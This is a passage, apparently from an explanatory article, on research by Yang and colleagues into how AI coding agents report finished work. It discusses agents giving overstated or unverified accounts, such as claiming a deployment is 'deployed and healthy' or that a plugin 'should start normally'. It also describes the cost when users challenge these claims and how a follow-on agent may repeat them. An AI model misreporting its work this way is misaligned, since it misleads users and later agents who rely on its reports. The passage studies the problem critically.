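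Qualifications can be short. For the plugin that "should start normally", Yang and colleagues suggest reporting in two sentences that startup with the stand-in took 19 milliseconds and that startup in the real program remains to be checked. The reader learns what worked, under what condition, and what to try next. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether reports in this form lead readers to better decisions.

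Skipping the check also has drawbacks. When users challenged a claim, sorting it out took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time. A tenth of the cases took more than half an hour. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 18 percent in other sessions, though some of that dissatisfaction must have been with software that still didn't work.

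These are also only the errors that somebody caught. The next reader of a report is often another agent, which continues the work in a new session and relies on the report to know what has already happened. If it reads "deployed and healthy", it has little reason to look up which version the health check covered, and it will probably repeat the claim in its own report.
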